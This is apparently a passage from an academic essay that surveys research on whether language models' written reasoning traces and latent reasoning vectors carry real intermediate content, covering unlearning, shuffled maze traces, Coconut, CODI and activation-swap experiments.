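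Unlearning at least one step changed the answer in 22–71% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions. Inserting a mistake into the text changed the answer in 16–65% of cases, and unlearning had the larger effect in 12 of 16 comparisons. Unlearning was also fairly precise. On average, the models kept the same answers to about 95% or more of the other questions from the same set, and their scores on a general exam barely changed.

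This experiment tests whether a step expresses information that the model also relies on internally. It does not test whether a model reads its own steps, because the altered models wrote nothing before answering. In the multiplication example, a model could do all its work internally and write "17 × 20 = 340" as an accurate description of that work, without using the written step to reach its answer. Tutek and colleagues tested ordinary chat models, and they used questions about facts partly because arithmetic is harder to unlearn. The results may therefore not carry over to reasoning models or to arithmetic.

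People were also poor at identifying the steps that mattered. Participants' ratings of how strongly each step supported the answer correlated at only 0.15 with the effect of unlearning that step.

### Training on the wrong traces

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, went furthest in separating a trace's usefulness from its meaning. They trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes, using traces from A*, a standard search algorithm. Each trace recorded the squares that the algorithm considered or finished with. Unlike English reasoning, these traces have an exact meaning, so a program can check whether each step is valid for the maze.

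They trained one model on 500,000 mazes with correct traces and another on the same mazes with the traces shuffled, so that each maze came with another maze's trace. The final answer in both training sets was the correct path. On new mazes of the same type, a model trained without traces found a correct path 10.0% of the time, compared with 79.9% for the model trained on correct traces and 83.3% for the one trained on shuffled traces. None of the traces that the shuffled-trace model wrote before a correct path were valid. With cave-like mazes, its advantage over the correct-trace model was much larger, with success rates of 89.1% and 56.2%.

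On the cave-like mazes, further training that rewarded only correct paths raised the accuracy of the model trained on correct traces from 56.2% to 89.1%. Among its correct answers, the share with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

These results show that we can't conclude a model uses what a trace means to us just because the trace improves its answers. They don't establish that the tokens were filler, because a token that is invalid as a record of A* could still carry information in a private code. Editing the traces would be one way to test for this. The results also don't show that ordinary language models work like the maze models, which never encountered the words or symbols in any other setting. Valmeekam and colleagues found broadly similar results when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on mazes, but in the experiments with invented facts, Qwen3-4B usually followed the ordinary content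 of its steps.

### A written step under the five criteria

The step "17 × 20 = 340" meets the information criterion if, across many problems, the number the model writes varies with the correct product. The question already determines the product, so writing it down adds no information in Shannon's sense, but it puts the product in a form that later forward passes can use directly.

Researchers have to test whether a model uses its written steps separately for each kind of problem. The step meets this criterion if changing it to 350 leads the model to answer 418 or to correct the mistake. If the model recomputes the answer without acknowledging the mistake, the test doesn't show whether it used the step.

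Under the error criterion, the step could be judged by two different standards. In ordinary arithmetic, "17 × 20 = 350" is false, whatever the model does with it. People set that standard, as they do for a printed multiplication table. On a selection theory, the model's own standard comes from its training, and developers usually reward only the final answer. If a false step reliably helps the model reach correct answers, it may be doing what training selected it to do. Its content for the model could then differ from its content in English, and the maze experiments show that training can widen such a gap.

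The evocation criterion is too easy to meet here. In a trace for the wrong maze, steps lead to further steps about that same maze, so the trace meets the criterion even though its content has no bearing on the correct path.

The deliberation criterion concerns what a state is available for, so it is not enough for a trace to look like deliberation, or for the model to be able to quote it. A model can also quote a novel from its prompt without treating it as true. Stich's notion of integration suggests a better test. After changing 340 to 350 in the trace, a researcher could ask whether the first product is divisible by 7, whether it is larger than 345, and what 170 × 20 is. If the model answered all of these as though the product were 350, the written step would be available for reasoning in much the way that a belief is. Existing experiments mostly test one use at a time, so they provide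 only partial evidence of this availability. Remarks such as "wait" may suggest that the model also meets Boghossian's taking condition, though a model can learn to write them without assessing anything.

If a step passed this test, we would have good reason to attribute it to the whole system rather than just a part, because every later pass can use it.

### Are traces thoughts?

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, argue against calling these tokens reasoning or thinking. They criticize the "aha moment" that the developers of DeepSeek-R1 reported when their model wrote "aha" in the middle of a problem. A person says "aha" after a sudden change in their internal state. Kambhampati and colleagues say that a model has no such state, and that its next pass differs from the last only by one more token in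 its input.

The text determines what the next pass has to work with, but each pass also has internal states of its own, and the J-space experiments found that changing those states can change a model's conclusions. Researchers could test whether "aha" accompanies a relevant change in these states. *Thought Anchors* found that sentences about uncertainty are influential, which is some reason not to dismiss phrases like "aha" as decoration.

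Their other arguments concern how people use traces. On unfamiliar mazes, the length of a trace had almost no correlation with the work A* needed to do, although many people take a long trace as a sign of hard thinking. A model trained on complex mazes sometimes wrote until it ran out of space when there were no walls. In a study with human participants, seeing a trace or its summary made people more likely to trust an answer, whether or not it was correct. DeepSeek-R1's long traces were the most useful for training smaller models, but people rated them the least interpretable. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest treating a trace as an addition to the prompt that the model has learned to write because it makes a correct answer more likely.

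That description is compatible with the trace being reasoning. A person's notes on paper also make a correct answer more likely, because the person reads and uses them. Models often read and use their traces in the same way on hard arithmetic and on chains of invented facts. Traces leave out some of the causes of an answer, but people's explanations of their own conclusions often do too, so the omission doesn't settle whether a trace is reasoning.

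The better case for calling a step a thought therefore depends on what happens when someone changes it, not on its wording. "Thought" is a reasonable word for a step whose content the model uses in reaching its conclusions, at least for people who don't think thoughts require consciousness. The word is misleading for a whole trace that nobody has tested. Most users never see the trace. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not show the tokens their leading models write before answering, and users may get a summary instead. A summary that the model never reads back plays no part in reaching the answer.

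## Reasoning steps that are never written down

In latent reasoning, a language model passes a vector to its next step instead of choosing a word, and writes only the answer. For example, a model multiplying 17 by 24 might compute six vectors and then write "408".

### Coconut and its successors

Normally, a model picks a token and starts the next pass from that token's entry in a table of vectors. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, left out the choice of token. Their method, Coconut, uses the top-layer vector itself as the next input:

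*e*(*x*₁), …, *e*(*x*ᵢ), *h*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₊₁, …

Here *e*(*x*) is the table entry for token *x*, and *h*ᵢ is the top-layer vector at position *i*, where a special marker switches the model into latent mode. A second marker switches it back to writing. In latent mode, a result that first appears in the top layer can reach the bottom layer without being reduced to a single token.

Training begins with written reasoning steps. At stage *k*, vectors replace the first *k* steps, and the stages continue until no written steps are left. The training loss covers only the remaining text, so it rewards a vector for helping to predict that text, not for preserving the step it replaced.

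With GPT-2, a small model from 2019, Coconut solved 34.1% of the school-level word problems in GSM8K. The same model solved 42.9% with written steps and 16.5% with none. On ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles with many dead ends, Coconut scored 97.0%, compared with 77.5% for written steps. Hao and colleagues suggest that one vector can hold several possible next steps, which lets the model search them in parallel. But they also trained a version with a fixed "pause" token in place of each vector, and it scored 96.6% on ProsQA, so the model can solve these puzzles without passing information through the vectors. On GSM8K that version scored only 24.1%, ten points below Coconut, which is better evidence that the vectors' contents matter there.

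Later methods mostly changed how the vectors are made. CODI (Shen et al., 2025) trains one model both as a teacher that writes its steps and as a student that uses vectors. Training moves the student's internal state just before the answer closer to the teacher's. SIM-CoT also trains each vector against the text of a particular step. CoLaR compresses the written steps and samples each vector from a learned distribution. Soft Thinking needs no extra training because it averages the table entries of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives "ant" 60% and "bee" 40%, the next input is 0.6*e*(ant) + 0.4*e*(bee).

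Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026), in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, abandoned the step-by-step order. Their model starts from random noise and refines a block of eight vectors together, usually in 20 rounds. A separate decoder can turn the finished block into written steps.

### Four properties of a valid thought

Researchers usually judge these methods by accuracy and by how many tokens they save, but Seddik and Fard (2026) wanted to test what the vectors contain. In *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, they call a set of latent thoughts valid if it meets two conditions. Each thought must be able to replace the text it stands for without changing what the model is likely to write next, and two contexts must share a thought exactly when they lead to the same distribution of outputs. They prove that, for a finite set of inputs, a set of latent thoughts is valid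 exactly when it has four properties in their strongest form.

**Causality** is the replacement condition. If *x* is the question, *u* the written reasoning, *T* the latent thought and *v* the text that follows, then

*P*(*v* | *x*, *u*) = *P*(*v* | *x*, *T*)

To measure it, they compare the model's predictions after *T* with its predictions after *u*. If *D*(*T*) is the average divergence between the two, and *D*(∅) is the divergence when the model gets no thought at all, the share of the reasoning that *T* recovers is

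*R* = 1 − *D*(*T*)/*D*(∅)

A thought passes if *R* is closer to 1 than to the score of random vectors of the same size.

**Minimality** means that a thought keeps what the output depends on and nothing else. If someone mentions that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* and then asks whether 13 is prime, the thought should leave out *Hamlet*. The test measures how much the thought, *T*, helps the model produce the output, and how much it helps the model restate the question once it has the output. An ideal thought scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second.

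**Separability** requires different thoughts for contexts whose outputs differ in meaning, such as "Is 13 prime?" and "Is 14 prime?". Seddik and Fard fit a linear map from thoughts to numerical summaries of the outputs, then count how often a mapped thought is closer to the outputs for its own question than to those for another. To pass, thoughts must score higher than numerical summaries of the questions alone.

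**Stability** requires that rewording an output leave the thought unchanged, and that the thought reflect how the model's answers vary when it answers the same question repeatedly. The researchers tested only the second requirement. They sampled eight outputs per question and checked whether the thoughts could be used to predict which questions got outputs with more than one meaning. The score is an AUROC, so guessing gives 50%, and predictions from the thought must again score higher than predictions from the question alone.

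The table gives the results for three trained methods on Llama 3.2 1B, with the comparison score in brackets where there is one.

| Measure | CODI | SIM-CoT | CoLaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causality: reasoning recovered | 89.0% (64.2%) | 92.2% (74.1%) | 2.1% (4.7%) |
| Minimality: help with the output | 4.3% | 10.4% | 28.3% |
| Separability | 98.8% (91.3%) | 99.6% (91.6%) | 99.2% (95.4%) |
| Stability | 79.0% (56.4%) | 80.8% (57.4%) | 62.6% (60.2%) |

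CODI and SIM-CoT meet three of the four criteria, failing only minimality. CoLaR meets separability and, narrowly, stability. Soft Thinking and a noisier variant of it fail all four, as does Coconut's feedback loop without Coconut's training.

CODI's 89.0% is less impressive than it sounds, since random vectors recover 64.2%. The comparison with vectors from a different question is more telling. These recover only 39.9%, less than random vectors do, so the model must be responding to something in them. The failures on minimality are harder to interpret. The test puts the thought into a prompt unlike those in the model's training data, so a low score could mean that the model can't use the thought in that prompt, not that the thought lacks the relevant information.

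### What the four properties leave out

Separability and the tested half of stability are versions of the information criterion that use a simple decoder. Causality is a version of the use criterion, because it concerns what happens when the thought replaces the text. Minimality matches none of the five criteria and seems unnecessary for representation, since a road map with an advertisement on the back still represents the roads.

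None of the properties captures error. They are measured against the model's own output, so if a model is going to answer "13 is divisible by 3", a valid thought must lead to that answer as reliably as to a correct one. Seddik and Fard found that low scores correlate with wrong answers, but that doesn't determine what a vector is supposed to stand for. The properties don't capture evocation either, unless leading to the right output counts. For deliberation, the causality test checks only how a thought is used to continue one answer, not whether the model could reason from it in other ways or report it.

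Another gap is that a vector containing only "408" could let the model finish its answer and distinguish 17 × 24 from other questions, even though "408" is the conclusion rather than a step towards it. Two other papers address this problem more directly. *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (2026), which concerns reasoning about images, distinguishes whether a latent state is informative from whether the answer has to depend on it. *CALR* (2026), which examines latent states made of visual features or codes, requires that the answer rely on the latent states and that those states carry a valid derivation, which "408" alone does not.

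### Removing one step at a time

In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested individual steps in Coconut and CODI models that reason in six vectors. They replaced one vector with zeros, let the model recompute everything after it, and recorded how often the answer changed.

No single step was necessary for most questions. For several models, removing one step changed around 10–20% of answers or more on GSM8K. On commonsense questions, it mostly changed fewer than 10%. Some steps mattered more than others, and in several models the middle ones mattered most. Coconut's answers generally changed more often than CODI's, and larger models were less sensitive. These rates may understate how much the models rely on their vectors, because two vectors may carry the same result, like the units in the "two-wire" network.

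Li and colleagues measured influence between steps by removing step *t* and checking how far the model's predictions at a later step *s* shifted. They did this both for models with latent steps and for models that write their steps. With written steps, at least 60% of the measured influence was between neighboring steps, so the steps formed something close to a chain. Latent steps had many more long-range links. In Coconut, an early step often affected the last one directly.

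This difference in organization is real, but it isn't evidence against reasoning. In a good derivation, a result can be used in a later step without being used in the next one. In the multiplication, 17 × 20 = 340 is used in the final sum but not in the step in between, 17 × 4 = 68.

The steps also seem to keep alternatives open for longer than the model's output suggests. On yes-or-no questions that a model answered differently on different attempts, its predicted answer leaned strongly one way from early on, but a probe still found support for the other answer until the last step. This doesn't establish whether the model could still have used that support.

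### Content or extra computation?

Replacing a vector with zeros is a crude intervention. Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to choose chess moves after latent reasoning. The model made legal moves 61% of the time with its own vectors and 9% with zeros. But replacing the vectors with random noise, or with one fixed vector for every board, made no measurable difference. Noise destroys information about the board as thoroughly as zeros do, so the drop must have occurred because zeros were an unusual input for the model. Li and colleagues can partly answer this objection, because in a check on one CODI model, other replacements such as an average vector gave a similar pattern across steps.

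In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) swapped latent steps between questions. Coconut's accuracy with Llama 3 8B barely changed, from 60.9% to 61.0%, while swapping written steps lowered accuracy from 62.8% to 43.4%. They conclude that the latent steps are placeholders. That may be right for this model, but they had trained it on logic puzzles and ran the swaps on general-knowledge questions, and it may never have learned to use latent steps for questions of that kind.

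How much latent reasoning models need their vectors depends heavily on the task. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, cut latent reasoning short and found that Coconut and CODI rarely needed any of their vectors for logic puzzles, including ProsQA, but did need some for arithmetic. When they trained models that could each answer with or without vectors, the vectors gave almost no advantage on the puzzles. This undermines the claim that Coconut does well on them by using its vectors to search.

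The arithmetic vectors were also surprisingly readable. In one problem, someone solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe converted Coconut's vectors into tokens, the top tokens included 30, 40 and 70, in that order. Depending on the model, they found a complete correct derivation in 65–93% of correctly answered problems, if they let operands come from the question. They found derivations from other problems in at most 8%. They then checked each step three times by changing a number in the question and seeing whether the decoded result changed to match. In the Coconut version of GPT-2, every step passed all three checks in 67% of correct answers.

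These checks show that the vectors carry the intermediate results, but not that the model uses them, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge. Changing the question changes everything the model computes from it, not just the vector.

### Content without public meaning

A written "340" means 340 to anyone who reads it, whatever the model does with it. A latent step comes between question and answer, as a deliberate step would, and later passes can read it. But nobody has used it to say anything, so it has no established meaning, and its content has to come from its causes and effects.

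Converting a vector into words doesn't settle what the vector represents, because some of the content may come from the decoder. In one set-up that Ouali and colleagues tested, the decoder's written version of the latent thought reached the correct answer on 53.2% of problems, but the model answering from the same thought was right on only 47.1%. They describe some of the failures as correct thoughts that the model misread. It is equally possible that the decoder, which writes token by token, corrected thoughts that were slightly wrong. If content depends on the system's own consumer, as Landau and Keren hold, the answering model's reading should count for more, because the decoder is an outside reader, like the forester who counts tree rings.

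For some of these methods, training can supply a standard of correctness. Ouali and colleagues encode written derivations as vectors and then train the model to produce those vectors, so on a selection theory each vector is supposed to encode something in particular. SIM-CoT ties individual vectors to individual steps. Coconut trains its vectors only to improve the text that follows. One of them might have no content that any single sentence expresses, and it would then be hard to say when it was wrong.

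### Evidence for a step in reasoning

The best way to rule out mere extra computation is to give the model a vector with a different intermediate result and see whether the answer changes in the way that result predicts. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, did this with a small CODI model and a task whose intermediate results are known exactly. From inputs *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, the model has to compute

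*s*₂ = *x*₁*x*₂ + 1 and *s*₃ = *s*₂*x*₃ + 1

keeping only the remainder after division by 50. For the inputs 3, 4 and 5, *s*₂ is 13 and the answer, *s*₃, is 16.

The value of *s*₂ was readable at all six latent steps. Liang and Pan then inserted activations from a run with the same *x*₃ but a different *s*₂. This changed the answer mainly when they did it at the marker that opens latent reasoning or at the first two steps. The swap alone doesn't show whether the inserted vector carried *s*₂ or already carried the final answer, since either would produce the other run's answer. In another experiment, they corrupted *x*₃ and restored the latent steps from a correct run. If those steps held the answer, the model should have recovered, but it never did. The model evidently kept *s*₂ in its latent steps, read *x*₃ directly from the question, and combined them at the end.

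This is the strongest evidence so far that a latent vector can serve as a reasoning step, but it is limited to short problems. With four or more operations, only the last one or two intermediate results were reliably readable. The model seems to rely on the fact that some operations discard information about earlier results. For example, multiplying by 10 and keeping the remainder after division by 50 leaves only five possible values. When Liang and Pan used a prime divisor instead, only multiplication by zero could turn different values into the same one, and the signs of step-by-step reasoning mostly disappeared.

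A single swap could distinguish these possibilities if the two questions also differed in their remaining steps. Suppose a model is computing 17 × 20 + 68, and a researcher swaps in the vector from the first step of 35 × 10 + 12. If the vector carries the intermediate result, 350, the model should answer 418. If it carries the other question's final answer, the model should answer 362. If the vector only provides extra computation, the answer should stay at 408, and it should also stay at 408 if the researcher swaps in noise or a fixed vector instead.

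An answer of 418 would meet the use criterion. It would also meet a fairly strict reading of the evocation criterion, because the 350 leads to a further result that depends on it. To test for deliberation, the researcher would have to keep the same vector and vary the question, asking whether the first product is larger than 345, or what it is. A person's private shorthand can pass this kind of test even though nobody else can read it, so a lack of public meaning doesn't rule out deliberation. But the test requires a model that can answer many kinds of question from its latent steps, and researchers have mostly trained these models to give one kind of answer.
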